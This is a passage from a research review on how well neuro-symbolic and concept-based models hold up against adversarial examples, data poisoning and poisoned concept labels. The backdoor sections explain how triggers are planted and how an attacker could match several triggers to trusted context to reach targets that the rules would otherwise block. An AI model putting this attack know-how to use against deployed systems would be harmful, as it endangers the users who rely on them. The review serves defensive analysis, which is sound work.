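When the system uses rules, the weakness per image hardly changes as the task gets longer. The system loses more accuracy over five images mainly because the attacker has five chances to cause a misreading. In the neural model, the weakness per image rises with the length of the task, probably because the layers that learned to add or count become easier to exploit. Richards and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the learned operation. Replacing that operation with an exact rule removes its weakness but doesn't correct misread digits.

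However, besides using the rule, the neuro-symbolic model first has to express each image as a digit, and this step alone might make it more robust. Richards and colleagues cite work by Sitawarin and colleagues in which an intermediate representation made a model more robust even though another neural network, not a set of rules, processed it. Separating the two effects would require a third model that identifies the digits and then learns to add them.

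### Where rules made little difference or did harm

On CIFAR-10, the attack removed nearly all of every model's accuracy. Richards and colleagues write that the neural model had higher accuracy under attack than the models with rules, but the accuracies inferred from their figures are 2.2% for the neural model and up to 4.1% for the models with rules. At accuracies this low, the difference has little practical importance.

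The concept table for CIFAR-10 offers so little protection because many classes differ by only one concept. An automobile has wheels and is transportation, while a ship is just transportation, so an automobile with its wheels hidden is classified as a ship. Only "has retractable claws" separates a cat from a dog, and only "has antlers" separates a deer from a horse. An attacker needs to change only one concept prediction, and the result still satisfies the rules.

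On the leaf and speech tasks, the models with rules did clearly worse than the neural ones. Richards and colleagues do not test an explanation, but the rules may add very little on these tasks. A neural network can learn to identify a species directly from a picture, with no intermediate arithmetic that an exact program could do better. Splitting the decision into shape, margin and texture then gives the attacker three predictions to target, and an error in one may be enough to change the result. The speech program needs even more intermediate facts, with 24 possible phonemes in each of six positions.

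Richards and colleagues conclude that, when both kinds of model perform equally well, the neuro-symbolic ones offer better assurance only for logical operations such as counting and arithmetic. This claim is much narrower than "robust by design", and the results support it fairly well.

### The Pathfinder shortcut

Each Pathfinder image has 32 by 32 pixels. The network gives a probability that each of the 1,024 pixels contains a dot, and a probability for each of 1,984 links between neighbouring pixels. The program then infers from these probabilities whether the links connect the dots. If the network worked as intended, a plot of the probabilities would look like the dots and lines in the image.

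Richards and colleagues made such plots and found instead that the models used the same small group of facts for every image, wherever the real dots and lines were, and switched a single dot on or off to produce the answer. In this reasoning shortcut, the network in effect worked out the answer by itself and passed it to the program through that dot.

The models with the shortcut were about as accurate as the neural model, but the attack removed 97.1% to 99.0% of their accuracy, compared with 71.3% for the neural model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the most vulnerable model, which had the highest accuracy of all at 73.4%. Checking the plots would have alerted the developer, which is an advantage of having concepts that a person can inspect.

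Richards and colleagues link the weakness to the shortcut, which is plausible because an attacker only has to flip one dot to change the answer. But the experiment doesn't include a Scallop model that solves Pathfinder properly, so we can't tell how much of the weakness comes from the shortcut. A proper solution might be fragile too, since one missing link can break a path. On the leaf and speech tasks, the models with rules were also easier to fool than the neural models they were compared with, and Richards and colleagues report no shortcut there.

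### Corruption, confidence and the number of proofs

Richards and colleagues also tested corrupted inputs, such as images with fog or motion blur, and used the same measure, the share of accuracy lost.

| Task | Lost to corruption, neural | Lost to corruption, rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, 2 images | 37.8 | 20.0–26.3 |
| Sum, 3 images | 48.3 | 35.2–35.3 |
| Sum, 5 images | 58.4 | 47.6–47.9 |
| Count, 2 images | 10.2 | 6.5–6.7 |
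| Count, 3 images | 15.5 | 8.8–10.1 |
| Count, 5 images | 27.8 | 13.4–14.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.6 | 18.6–21.7 |
| Leaves | 30.2 | 27.5–30.2 |

The rules again helped with digits and made little difference on photographs. On leaves, the models with rules lost no more accuracy than the neural model under corruption, but considerably more under attack.

Robustness is easier to manage if a system's confidence is reliable, because the system can then pass doubtful cases to a person. Richards and colleagues tested this by grouping answers by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. On most digit tasks, the average gap was about the same for the neural model and the models with rules, but on CIFAR-10 it was 0.127 for the neural model and 0.161 to 0.177 for the models with rules. The largest gap in any group was usually worse for the models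 with rules. When counting over five images, for example, it was 0.321 for the neural model and at least 0.650 for the others. Richards and colleagues explain that Scallop's scores for all possible answers need not add up to 1, which worsens its results on this measure.

Changing k, the number of proofs the system uses, had almost no effect on security. Richards and colleagues had reason to expect an effect, because each extra proof gives the attacker another path for gradients. When they took models trained with a larger k and used only the single best proof at test time, the share of accuracy lost on the sum of three digits went from 6.6% to 6.2% for one model and from 6.7% to 6.5% for another. On speech it went from 84.9% to 85.1%. When a network is confident, the best proof already has most of the probability, so the other proofs may add little for either the system or the attacker. A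 larger k may have had one benefit on speech, where the accuracy gap between well-represented and under-represented groups of speakers fell from 11.2 percentage points with k = 3 to 2.6 with k = 20.

### Whether the attack was strong enough

An attack can only find weaknesses that its search reaches, so the real worst case may be worse than the reported one. For the digit tasks, the limit of 0.03 was very small. Ordinary corruption removed about 35% of the accuracy on the sum of three digits even with rules, while the attack removed less than 7%. For comparison, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) trained networks on small pictures of clothing to resist changes of up to 0.1 or 0.2, and it notes that robustness depends heavily on the chosen limit. The good results for digits might therefore not hold under a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, the same limit left almost no accuracy in any model,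 so it could hardly reveal a difference between them. Testing each task at several limits would solve both problems.

The search method is less of a worry for conventional networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that standard PGD typically comes within 1% of a combination of attacks that needs much more computation. That result may not carry over to a logic program, whose gradients can disappear and make a system seem safer than it is.

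Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and it reaches a junction with both. If the network gives each a probability of exactly 1, lowering either one slightly does not change the decision, because the other is enough to make the car stop. Both gradients are then zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction in which to change the input, even though hiding both the light and the pedestrian would make the car go.

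Addition is less exposed to this problem because every digit affects the sum. The results for different values of k are also reassuring, though they test only one way of changing the gradients. A more direct check would be to attack the digit classifier without going through the program and count how many sums change. If this attack changed many more sums than the original attack, the original gradients were too weak.

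Manginas and colleagues use a method that proves accuracy cannot fall below a certain level, whereas an attack shows only that it can fall at least as far as it did. With a limit of 0.001, they could guarantee correct answers for 90.6% of two-digit sums and about 77% to 78% of five-digit sums. Accuracy stayed above these levels for both lengths of sum under the attack by Richards and colleagues, even though its limit was 30 times as large. The two teams used different networks, so the figures aren't upper and lower bounds for either system, but they suggest that an attack and a proof can together leave a lot of uncertainty about the worst case.

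The study's main tables give one value for each model, with no range over repeated training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. Richards and colleagues also acknowledge that they mostly used academic data sets and examined only some of the available methods.

### Attacks on other systems with concepts

The digit results fit a theorem by Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*. In the system they study, a network predicts attributes such as colour and shape, and a probabilistic circuit learned from data turns them into a class. Chen and Zhao measure an attack by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in all the probabilities. On the assumption that the network predicts the attributes independently, they prove that

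worst change in the classes ≤ worst change in the attributes taken together ≤ sum of the worst changes in each attribute

The same reasoning applies to ordinary digit addition. In the attack described earlier, the first digit's probabilities moved from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7, a distance of 0.5. The probability of the sum 7 fell from 0.74 to 0.34, that of 9 rose from 0.18 to 0.63, and that of 5 fell from 0.08 to 0.03, a distance of 0.45. The program slightly reduced the change because 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 both equal 7.

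Chen and Zhao conclude that the circuit is "free for robustness". The theorem shows that the circuit can't enlarge the change in probabilities, but a fairly small change may be enough to alter the most likely answer, so the theorem doesn't show that the circuit protects the system. It also doesn't cover systems that use a rule to revise their concepts, as in the problem Teso described. In the earlier example of two cameras and one traffic light, the strong attack moved the second camera's prediction by 0.79, and the rule then moved the first camera's by 0.89. The rule could enlarge the change because the system rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

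Chen and Zhao attacked the attributes directly, usually one at a time. They compared their circuit with an ordinary concept bottleneck model and with Deep Concept Reasoner, a system that learns logical rules over its concepts. All three were at least 98.5% accurate on the original images. The circuit was generally the most robust, but its accuracy on sums of five digits fell below 40% when each pixel could change by 0.11.

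That is a poor result, because Chen and Zhao had made the task unusually easy to defend. They included only certain combinations of digits, chosen so that any two with different sums differed in all five positions. If an attacker changes one digit, the other four should still identify the answer. But the altered combination never occurs in the training data, so the circuit may give the right answer little weight. In most real tasks the classes are closer together. Chen and Zhao took one of their data sets from a larger collection of traffic signs, some of which differ in only one attribute.

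On the traffic signs, an attack on one attribute also damaged the predictions of others. A network does not necessarily detect two concepts separately just because they have separate names. In this data set, every diamond-shaped sign is white, so the network may use the shape to recognise the colour. If it does, an attacker who disguises the shape changes both predictions. The error here spreads inside the network before any reasoning starts, whereas in Teso's example it spreads through the rules.

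Studies of whether named concepts make concept bottleneck models more robust have attacked different predictions and reached different results. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) introduced attacks that erase a concept from the model's predictions or add a false one, and found the models vulnerable. Chen and Zhao report that Rasheed and colleagues (2024) attacked the final class prediction instead and found such models more robust than standard networks.

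Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, argue that the two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of change. They compared a concept bottleneck model with a standard classifier on pictures of birds from an image generator. An attacker could alter either the numbers from which the generator produces a picture, which changes the picture smoothly, or the named concepts inside the generator. The concept bottleneck model was more robust than the standard classifier to the smooth changes but less robust to the changes in concepts.

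Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attack the pixels of real photographs. Some of the changed answers may also have been reasonable, because a bird that the generator draws with different wings may be a different species. Their results still support the more general point that both kinds of model become less stable when the classes resemble each other. This fits the poor results on CIFAR-10, where a single concept often separates two classes.

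Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Using 15 species of bird, he calculated the smallest change to a model's concept values that would alter its answer, and found that a very small change was enough for a standard model. But someone who can only edit a photograph can't change the concept values directly. Sridhar proves that, under certain assumptions, a larger change in the concepts requires a larger change in the pixels, but this doesn't prove that a small change in the concepts needs only a small change in the pixels.

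In all these attacks, a person might still notice the misread concept. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes an attack designed to avoid this by searching for an image that looks unchanged and gives the same concept predictions but a different output. During the search, it reverses or cancels pixel changes that are about to alter a concept prediction.

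Such a mismatch is possible even in digit addition, because the program uses all the probabilities and not just the most likely digits. Suppose that after an attack the network reads the first image as a 3 with probability 0.4, a 4 with 0.3 and a 5 with 0.3, and the second as a 4 with 0.4, a 3 with 0.35 and a 5 with 0.25. The most likely digits are still 3 and 4. But the sum 7 has a probability of only 0.265, while 8 has 0.325, because three pairs add up to it. A display that listed only the most likely digits would show 3 and 4 next to the answer 8. That mistake is easy to spot in addition, but it would be much harder to notice in a program with dozens of concepts.

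## Poisoned training data: when the rules block a backdoor

An evasion attacker has to find a new change for each picture, while a backdoor attacker poisons the training data and later only has to add the trigger. In what they call the first systematic study of backdoor attacks on neuro-symbolic systems, Corallo and colleagues found that the rules in DeepProbLog can block a backdoor completely or barely hinder it. The outcome depends mostly on which answer the attacker wants and whether the rules use information the attacker cannot change.

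### DeepProbLog against a matched neural model

For each task, Corallo and colleagues trained a DeepProbLog model and a neural model with the same data, training procedure and image encoder, which is the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. In the neural model, a learned final layer turned those numbers directly into an answer, while DeepProbLog turned them into concepts and applied a fixed program. Any difference in the results should therefore come from the step after the encoder.

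There were four tasks:

- Addition: the system sees a picture of one digit, receives a second digit from 0 to 9 as a plain number, and adds the two.
- Multiplication: the system multiplies the same two digits.
- Clothing: the system identifies the item in a picture and receives the name of a second item. The rules require the two items to suit the same season and to go on different parts of the body.
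- Driving: the network predicts 21 yes-or-no concepts from a traffic scene, and the rules turn them into a combination of four actions (forward, stop, left and right).

The second digit and the second item of clothing are trusted context, meaning the attacker cannot alter them. The driving task has no trusted context.

The four attacks came from earlier research on neural networks and differ in their triggers. BadNet adds a small patch to the picture, WaNet bends the whole picture slightly, ReFool adds a fake reflection, and FTrojan spreads a faint pattern across the image. For each attack, Corallo and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training examples and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. On the arithmetic tasks, the poisoned models still got about 97% to 99% of ordinary inputs right.

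### Which answers a trigger can reach

Suppose that a trigger makes the network read every picture as the same digit. The attacker then controls one of the two numbers in the sum or product, and the trusted digit supplies the other. Reachability measures how much the attacker can do with that control:

R(t) = max over z of Pr[ K(z, c) = t ]

Here t is the answer the attacker wants, z is the digit the trigger forces, c is the trusted digit and K is the program. For each z, the formula computes the share of test inputs whose trusted digit would produce t, and picks the z with the largest share.

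In multiplication, an attacker who wants the answer 0 can make the network read every picture as a 0. The product is then 0 whatever the trusted digit is, so the reachability is 1.0. The reachability of 13 is 0, because 13 is a prime number larger than 9 and no two digits multiply to give it.

Two digits can multiply to 24 in four ways: 3 × 8, 4 × 6, 6 × 4 and 8 × 3. A trigger that forces an 8 works only when the trusted digit is 3, and a trigger that forces a 3, 4 or 6 also works with only one trusted digit. If all ten trusted digits are equally common, the reachability is therefore 0.1.

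The table compares these values with the success rates that Corallo and colleagues measured for BadNet. The success rate is the share of inputs redirected to the target.

| Target product | Best choice for the attacker | Reachability | Success, neural model | Success, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Force a 0; works with every trusted digit | 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | Force a 1; works with a trusted 1 | 0.1 | 0.801 | 0.082 |
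| 13 | None | 0 | 0.599 | 0.000 |
| 24 | Force a 3, 4, 6 or 8; each works with one trusted digit | 0.1 | 0.807 | 0.100 |
| 81 | Force a 9; works with a trusted 9 | 0.1 | 0.801 | 0.073 |

WaNet and ReFool gave the same pattern, with success rates on DeepProbLog of 0.963 and 0.913 for target 0, exactly 0 for target 13, and at most 0.088 for the others. The neural model's results varied widely between runs. Its average of 0.599 for target 13 has a standard deviation of 0.489, as we would expect if the attack worked almost perfectly in three runs and failed in two.

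In addition, no single forced digit can fix the answer the way a 0 does in multiplication. For the target sums 0, 9 and 13, the reachability is about 0.1, and no attack succeeded on DeepProbLog more than 10.1% of the time. On the neural model, BadNet, WaNet and ReFool each succeeded at least 84% of the time.

The rules also seem to weaken the attack during training. Suppose an attacker labels pictures containing the trigger with the sum 0. Unless the trusted digit is 0, no reading of the picture can produce that sum, so that sum has zero probability whatever the network outputs, and the example provides no useful gradient. The digit classifier therefore learns nothing from about nine in ten of the poisoned examples.

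With a target sum of 9, the network can learn from every poisoned example, but the examples conflict. The trigger should make the network read a 5 when the trusted digit is 4, and a 2 when the trusted digit is 7. The network doesn't see the trusted digit, so it can't learn both. Success rates range from 0.003 when the trusted digit is 0 to 0.303 when it is 4, possibly because different training runs settled on different digits.

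### What trusted context is worth

The rules gave less protection in the clothing task, because they allow many more combinations. A bag suits any season and is the only item in its position on the body, so it goes with everything except another bag. The rules will therefore rarely block an attacker who wants the answer "bag". The answer "T-shirt" is harder to force, because a T-shirt clashes with winter items such as ankle boots and with anything else worn on the upper body.

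| Target item | Reachability | BadNet success, neural model | BadNet success, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 0.812 | 0.999 | 0.816 |
| Trousers | 0.810 | 0.999 | 0.815 |
| T-shirt | 0.605 | 0.994 | 0.588 |
| Ankle boot | 0.566 | 0.999 | 0.567 |

The T-shirt results show why the attack's success rate closely matches reachability. Of 9,294 test inputs, 5,527 (59.5%) had a second item that goes with a T-shirt (trousers, sandals, sneakers or a bag). The attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of the inputs in each of these groups, and the rules blocked it on all the others. Three of the success rates in the table are slightly above the listed reachability, probably because the mix of test inputs varied slightly between trained models.

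In driving, the gate was open for every lawful action. The table gives the success rates for two of the attacks.

| Target action | BadNet, neural | BadNet, DeepProbLog | WaNet, neural | WaNet, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.979 | 0.973 | 0.512 | 0.585 |
| Stop | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.523 | 0.475 |
| No action | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.532 | 0.465 |
| Forward and stop | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.422 | 0.000 |

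The program derives "forward" only when some concepts favour going and none favour stopping, and "stop" only when some favour stopping and none favour going. No set of concepts can produce both, so the attack on "forward and stop" always failed. But all 21 concepts come from the picture, which the attacker controls. None comes from a trusted input, so a trigger can set them to whatever values "forward" requires. Reachability is therefore 1 for an action that the rules allow and 0 for one that they forbid.

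The answer "no action" never appears in the clean training data, so both models learned it only from the poisoned examples. DeepProbLog learned it almost as reliably as the neural model did, because the rules permit it.

Blocking "forward and stop" also provides only limited protection, since an attacker who wants a crash would choose "forward" at a red light. A developer could protect a neural model equally well with a single check that rejects contradictory commands.

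Corallo and colleagues suggest adding trusted constraints to tasks like this one. Suppose a car also has a radar whose readings the attacker cannot alter, and a new rule forbids "forward" whenever the radar detects an obstacle. If the radar detects an obstacle in 30 of 100 scenes, the reachability of "forward" falls from 1.0 to 0.7. Those 30 scenes are the ones in which driving on would cause a collision. The rule doesn't help at a red light with an empty junction, where the car would need another trusted source, such as a signal from the traffic light. A developer should therefore check which inputs the rules protect as well as how many.

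### When any wrong answer will do

In the untargeted experiments, any wrong answer counted as a success. The attacker relabelled each poisoned example with the next answer in a fixed order, so a sum of 13 became 14.

| Task | BadNet, neural | BadNet, DeepProbLog | WaNet, neural | WaNet, DeepProbLog | ReFool, neural | ReFool, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.984 | 0.926 | 0.556 | 0.864 | 0.820 | 0.832 |
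| Multiplication | 0.798 | 0.516 | 0.833 | 0.006 | 0.912 | 0.127 |
| Clothing | 0.997 | 0.783 | 0.983 | 0.738 | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| Driving | 0.946 | 0.957 | 0.441 | 0.429 | 0.832 | 0.815 |

The program does little to block the attack, because the poisoned labels fit the rules very well. If the picture shows a 5 and the trusted digit is 8, the network can produce the false sum of 14 by reading the 5 as a 6. This works for every digit except 9, so the network only has to learn to read the digit as one higher when the trigger is present. Corallo and colleagues found this pattern in the model's answers, nearly all of which had moved up by one.

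WaNet was more successful against DeepProbLog (0.864) than against the neural model (0.556). This doesn't prove that the rules made the system more vulnerable, since the neural model's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.242. In a separate test that doubled the strength of the bending, the rates were nearly equal, at 0.858 for the neural model and 0.881 for DeepProbLog. The gap in the main test may have arisen because DeepProbLog had an easier task. It could apply "one digit higher" to the picture alone, whereas the neural model had to learn how the trigger changed the answer for each combination of picture and trusted digit.

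Multiplication seems to be the exception. Corallo and colleagues attribute its better results to the large number of possible answers, which makes a mapping that fits the rules harder to find. The arithmetic gives a more exact explanation. To raise the product z × c by 1, the network would have to misread z as another digit z′ with z′ × c = z × c + 1, which is possible only when c is 1. With a trusted 4, for example, every product is a multiple of 4, so no misreading can turn 12 into 13. Most of the poisoned labels were therefore impossible under the rules and had little effect on what the network learned.

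The untargeted attack had low success rates because of the labels the attacker chose. On the same task, the targeted attack that changes the answer to 0 worked 99.9% of the time, and it makes every answer wrong except those that were already 0. An attacker who wanted to cause multiplication errors could use that attack instead, so the low untargeted rates are very weak evidence of how safe the system is.

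Targeted attacks that rarely produce the target answer can also do a lot of damage. When the target product was 24, the success rates were 0.137 for a trusted 3, 0.331 for a trusted 4, 0.367 for a trusted 6 and 0.144 for a trusted 8. In these cases the network read the other picture as an 8, a 6, a 4 and a 3, respectively. The rates add up to 0.979, so the trigger made the network report one of those four digits about 98% of the time. If each trained model settled on a single digit, it would have misread about 90% of the pictures containing the trigger. The product would still be right when the trusted digit was 0, so about 81% of the answers would be wrong, even though the attack's official success rate is 10%.

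These results suggest that the network learns the trigger whether or not the rules block the attacker's target. Corallo and colleagues checked this by plotting the encoder's output for different pictures. In DeepProbLog, the pictures with the trigger formed their own cluster when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, a lower share than in the neural model. A related test on addition varied the share of poisoned data. For the target 0, the attack's success on the neural model jumped from 0.010 with 2% of the data poisoned to 0.790 with 5%, while on DeepProbLog it stayed below 0.103 for every target at every level. The program protects the system without making the encoder itself more resistant. If a developer later reuses the encoder with different rules, the backdoor remains and may reach targets that the old rules blocked.

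### What the bound assumes

Corallo and colleagues describe reachability, which a developer can calculate before training, as an "attack-agnostic upper bound" on the success of a targeted attack. However, they define this bound on the assumption that the trigger produces the same concept for every input.

This assumption is stricter than necessary. If the forced digit varies from picture to picture but has no connection with the trusted digit, the attacker's overall success rate is an average of the rates for the individual digits, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The bound can fail when the attacker can match the forced digit to the context.

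For example, an attacker might plant ten triggers, one for each digit, and find out the trusted digit before choosing which to use. To get a sum of 9, the attacker would use the trigger for 5 with a trusted 4 and the trigger for 2 with a trusted 7. The sum is then 9 every time, although its reachability is only 0.1. Assuming that all trusted digits are equally common, the two kinds of attacker compare as follows:

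| Target | One fixed digit (reachability) | Digit matched to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum of 9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Sum of 13 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Product of 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Product of 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Product of 24 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The experiments did not include such an attacker, and training ten reliable triggers might be difficult. The last column is still the safer one to use if the context is trusted but not secret. For example, an attacker may be unable to change a car's speed limit but can easily read it from the sign.

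The clothing task is less exposed to this problem because the attacker's target is the same concept that the trigger forces. An attacker who wants "T-shirt" therefore gains nothing from having several triggers to choose from.

Reachability also depends on how common each context is. Corallo and colleagues calculate a second version for an attacker who doesn't know these frequencies and assumes that all contexts are equally likely. For the T-shirt, which goes with four of the ten items, the second version gives 0.4. The real value is 0.605 because those four items appear more often than the others. The second version is a useful estimate, but attack success can exceed it, as BadNet's did here at 0.588.

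### Averages and scores that need care

Corallo and colleagues compare reachability with a success rate averaged over all four attacks, including FTrojan, which failed to plant a backdoor in either model on addition or multiplication. Because it failed in both models, its failure is no evidence that the rules block backdoors. FTrojan did work on ordinary digit classification, but its success rate averaged only 0.604 and varied widely between runs. For a product of 0, the reported average on DeepProbLog is 0.766, but it would be 0.958 without FTrojan, so including FTrojan makes this target look much safer than it is.

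The averages for driving have a different problem, since they don't match the individual results. The four success rates for "forward" are 0.973, 0.585, 0.913 and 0.913, which average 0.846, but the comparison with reachability lists 0.684. The figures for "stop" and "no action" are also too low, so the individual results are a better guide.

The study's scoring of targeted attacks also seems to contain an error. By the study's definition, the success rate leaves out inputs whose right answer is already the target, so an attack that has no effect should score about 0. Yet FTrojan scored 0.190 for a target product of 0, 0.038 for 24 and 0.011 for 1, with almost the same values for both models. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 19 have a product of 0, four have a product of 24 and one has a product of 1, so the scores match the share of inputs that should have been left out. The breakdown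 by trusted digit also suggests this error, because for the target 0 it includes 1,033 inputs with a trusted 0, whose right answer is always 0.

The main contrasts still hold despite this. The success rate for a product of 13 is unaffected, since 13 is never the right answer, and a rate of 0.999 for a product of 0 is far above the 0.19 expected with no attack. But some of the low scores become hard to interpret. Ten of the 100 pairs add up to 9, so when the target is a sum of 9, an attack that always forces the same digit and an attack that fails completely would both score about 0.1.

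The study also has wider limits, several of which Corallo and colleagues acknowledge. Each example contained only one picture, whereas in many real tasks an attacker could tamper with several inputs at once. DeepProbLog was the only neuro-symbolic system in the comparison. Corallo and colleagues also leave for future work a stronger attacker who can poison the labels for concepts as well as final answers.

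### Poisoned concept labels

Concept labels are a realistic target for attackers. Developers may add them to prevent reasoning shortcuts, and concept bottleneck models normally depend on them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which introduced the design, lists this dependence as a drawback. The labels are often needed in large numbers, and Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* that many come from public lists of attributes or from crowd workers, which gives an attacker a chance to tamper with them.

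Even random labelling errors can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped concept labels, such as the colour of the upper parts, in a bird photograph dataset with 112 concepts, and changed the species labels at the same rate. With 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy in identifying species fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. Wrong concept labels alone lowered accuracy almost as much as both kinds of error together.

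Concept accuracy fell much less, from 96.5% to 85.4%, but with 112 concepts, that still raised the number of errors per picture from about 4 to about 16. About 23% of the concepts accounted for most of the loss. With 40% noise, their accuracy was below 40%, while the other concepts were still right more than 98% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the model's prediction were all in the less accurate group.

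Park and colleagues also tested whether a person could repair the damage by correcting the concepts at run time. When every concept was corrected, a model trained on clean labels identified 99.8% of the birds, but one trained with 40% noise identified only 53.1%. The final step of a concept bottleneck model is learned too, and in the second model it had learned from bad labels. A fixed program would still give the right answer whenever the concepts were right, however poor the training data.

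An attacker who chooses changes carefully can do more with far fewer of them. In the attack by Lai and colleagues, every poisoned example carries the same pattern of altered concept labels and the class the attacker wants, so the model learns to connect the two. An earlier version of the paper, by Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), gives results, as percentages, for the stronger of two variants on photographs of birds and of other animals. The pattern, or trigger, covered 20 of 116 concepts for the birds and 17 of 85 for the other animals.

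| Training data poisoned | Birds, attack success | Birds, ordinary accuracy | Animals, attack success | Animals, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.70 | – | 84.68 |
| 2% | 77.65 | 80.26 | 25.32 | 82.87 |
| 5% | 87.51 | 78.82 | 45.37 | 80.62 |
| 10% | 93.01 | 75.53 | 65.32 | 76.99 |

With 2% of the bird data poisoned, the attack usually worked and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. At 10%, ordinary accuracy fell by five to eight points, which might alert a careful developer.

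These success rates overstate the danger from someone who can only alter a photograph. In the tests, Lai and colleagues wrote the trigger directly into the model's predicted concepts, which they acknowledge an attacker could not normally do. The 2026 version adds a method that produces the trigger through small changes to the image. The complete attack succeeded 53.29% of the time, which is a much better measure of the practical risk and still a serious rate.

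Three computer vision experts had trouble spotting the altered concepts. Lai and colleagues showed them the concepts for 30 poisoned and 30 clean examples and asked which were poisoned. The experts' F1 scores were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. Calling every example poisoned would score 0.667, so the best expert did barely better. Inspecting concepts is of limited use when there are more than a hundred of them and the labels also contain many accidental mistakes.

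*Guarding the Gate*, by Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), proposes a defence called ConceptGuard, which divides the concepts into groups, trains a separate classifier on each group and lets the classifiers vote. With 5% of the data poisoned, ConceptGuard with four groups reduced the stronger attack's success rate on birds from 89.68% to 17.16%. The results depend heavily on the number of groups. On the animals, the attack success rate rose slightly from 63.81% without any defence to 67.54% with five groups, but fell to 9.24% with six.

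ConceptGuard also has a proof that a small enough trigger cannot change the result. The proof covers triggers of up to half the winning margin in the vote, because each concept in the trigger can corrupt at most one classifier, and a corrupted classifier can move one vote from the winner to a rival. With four classifiers, the margin is at most 4, so the proof covers triggers of at most two concepts. The measured improvement on the birds is encouraging, but that attack used 20 concepts, far more than the proof covers.

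Another option is to have a model write the concept labels, so that fewer people can tamper with them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tested a model that labels images using a few reference examples, and contaminated 20% of those examples with a conflicting concept. The model wrongly reported the intended concept in 23.2% of the images affected by the contamination, compared with 19.8% of ordinary ones. The small difference suggests that the model relied mainly on the written description of each concept. However, an error rate of about 20% without any attack is high, given how much random label errors damaged the bird classifier.

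Poisoned concept labels should be less effective against a system with fixed rules. Lai and colleagues give the example of a model that justifies the answer "wolf" by falsely reporting a tree. A concept bottleneck model can learn that link from poisoned data. A fixed program has no rule that leads from trees to wolves, and poisoned data cannot add one. In the multiplication task, an attacker with access to the digit labels could train the trigger more reliably, but still could not make the system output a product of 13. The rules would not offer this protection in driving, because they allow every dangerous action the attacker might want.

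## New points of attack: rules, knowledge, solvers and translation

A program can rule out a product of 13 only as long as nobody edits it. Corallo and colleagues built this condition into their experiments. They also describe the interface between the network and the rules as an additional target for attackers. To judge that claim, we need to separate the points of attack that exist only in neuro-symbolic systems from familiar ones whose effects now pass through rules.

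### A test for a new entry point

One simple way to tell whether a point of attack is new is to imagine replacing the symbolic program with a learned layer and leaving everything else unchanged. The point of attack is new if it would disappear along with the program, and old otherwise.

The attacks measured so far on DeepProbLog and Scallop use old entry points, altered inputs and poisoned data, which the same tests also used against neural models. An attacker can use gradients that pass through the rules to search for a harmful change, but the change is still made in the input. Concept labels are a borderline case of a new entry point, because concept bottleneck models also need them but have no fixed rules.

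Someone who can overwrite the rules on a company's server can often overwrite the network's parameters too, so the rules add little risk in that case. They add more when more people can change them than can change the network, for example when clinicians edit a list of drug interactions or a program imports facts from an outside supplier every night.

Whether neuro-symbolic AI adds new points of attack also depends on what it is compared with. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) warn in *SoK* that the attack surface expands significantly when developers combine several models with databases, tools and ordinary software into compound AI systems. A chatbot that looks up documents, for example, already has a database that someone could poison. Mättas and colleagues regard document retrieval and tool use on their own as adjacent to neuro-symbolic AI, and count a system as neuro-symbolic only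 if symbols with defined meanings take a direct part in learning or inference. By that definition, a poisoned set of facts that a logic engine reasons over is a neuro-symbolic weakness, but a poisoned document store is not.

Parmar's *Safety, security, and cognitive risks in neuro-symbolic AI* (2026) offers a threat model, a structured account of what an attacker might target. According to Corallo and colleagues, Parmar argues that neuro-symbolic systems are not inherently safe and divides their attack surface into five layers. The examples and last column below apply the test to those layers.

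| Layer | Example of an attack | New entry point? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural perception | Altered picture | No |
| Data | Poisoned training example | No, except perhaps for concept labels |
| Symbolic knowledge | Altered rule or fact | Yes |
| Reasoning | Problem that the solver cannot finish in time | Yes |
| Orchestration (software that passes work between the parts) | Altered message from the detector to the program | Only compared with a single network |

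Corallo and colleagues consider the threat model valuable but point out that it does not test how established frameworks behave when someone attacks their training. A developer can use the five layers to decide where to look for weaknesses, but not to estimate how often an attack on each layer would work or whether the symbolic layers remove more risk than they add.

An attacker must also be able to reach the entry point. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: remote use of the system, privileged control of its software, the ability to observe or influence its hardware through commands, and physical possession of the hardware. They argue that combining attacks can reduce the access each would need on its own. In their example, a remote user submits a malicious prompt that triggers a bug in a software library. The bug causes repeated access to certain memory cells, which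 disturbs neighbouring cells and flips bits in the network's parameters.

### The interface between scores and symbols

In the experiments by Corallo and colleagues, the attacker could reach the interface only through the network. The results therefore show how damage crosses the interface, but not what would happen if someone attacked it directly.

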